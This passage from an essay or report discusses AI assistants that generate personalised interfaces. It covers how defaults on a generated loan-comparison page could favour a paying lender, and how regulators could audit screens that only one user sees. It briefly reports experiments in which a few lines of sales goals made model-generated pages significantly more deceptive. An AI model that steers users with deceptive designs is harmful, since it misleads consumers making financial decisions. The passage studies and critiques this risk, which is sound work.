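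Fitting an interface to a person can also serve them well. Larger text helps someone with poor eyesight, and showing the total price first helps someone on a tight budget. But even simple tastes can be hard to apply. Peng, Bigham and Wu saw people who said they liked minimal screens choose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. A system that took their description literally would have removed useful information.

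Personalisation would be safer if it changed the style but not the facts that affect the decision. The traveller could have dark colours, big buttons and a sparse layout, but the screen would always show the free seats and the mandatory disclosures that Neely proposed. A host could also ask after the trip whether the traveller was glad to have paid for 14C, and use that answer instead of the rating. *Elicitive User Interfaces* acknowledges that a page which matches a preference better may not lead to better decisions, and leaves that for future work.

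### Comparing other companies' products

Control over the screen matters more when one company generates the page on which other companies' products compete, as Google could with the search tools that Search Engine Journal described. If people compare loans on such a page, the company that runs the assistant decides what every lender's offer looks like.

A generated page could favour a lender even if every number on it is correct. In the earlier loan example, the slider for the online lender's later rate needs a starting value. Over five years, the online lender ranks first if the slider starts at 6%, but the credit union does if it starts at 9%, and many borrowers will never move the slider. Even at 9%, the page could make the online lender rank first by assuming that the borrower repays after two years.

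A model might choose 6% because that is today's rate. But if the online lender paid the assistant's owner for each customer, the borrower couldn't tell whether the payment had influenced the choice. Advertising is already moving into conversations. Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search service was piloting "sponsored follow-up questions". Going further would take little effort, since nine lines of sales goals were enough to make pages significantly more deceptive in the shop experiments. The experiments don't show that any company has given such instructions to an assistant that consumers use.

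Comparison websites have had the same conflict of interest for years, and a bank's own calculator isn't impartial either. An assistant paid by subscription could be fairer than both, because its owner wouldn't gain from the borrower's choice of lender. The host could make this easier to believe by stating on the page whether any lender has paid, and by starting with the assumption the borrower gave, or asking for one.

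### Inspecting screens that only one person sees

Outsiders can catch deceptive design on ordinary websites because everybody can load the same page. A research team could therefore crawl 11,000 online shops, and in 2024, 26 privacy authorities together examined over 1,000 websites and apps. AI agents may make such checks cheaper. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an agent on 456 data brokers' websites to see how reliably it could complete requests about personal data and identify designs that discouraged those requests.

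The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online interfaces that deceive or unduly nudge people, and California doesn't accept consent that a company obtained through dark patterns. To enforce rules like these, somebody has to find out what people saw, which is hard when an assistant generates the screen. The screen a traveller gets when changing a flight depends on their conversation, their past choices and some chance, so an inspector who makes the same request may get a different one. The traveller's screen may also no longer exist by the time they complain.

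Suppose a host hides the free seats on 1% of the forms it shows to frequent business travellers, who are 5% of its users. That is one form in 2,000. Even if inspectors could perfectly imitate a random sample of users, the number of forms they would need for a 95% chance of seeing a single example is

```
ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 6,000
```

One example wouldn't show whether the form came from the host's policy or was an unusual output from the model. Real inspectors also use new accounts with no history, so they might never see the form.

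Inspectors would do better with records from the host. If hosts saved each screen and the instructions behind it, a regulator could count how often a paid seat was preselected and for whom. Declarative interfaces would make the counting easier. To protect people's privacy, the regulator should see only samples with the names removed.

Researchers without legal powers could ask volunteers to donate copies of their screens. They could also create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as a history of buying upgrades, and repeatedly send the same request from both. If the account with the upgrades kept getting 14C preselected and the other didn't, that would be evidence of steering that a single traveller could not have found.
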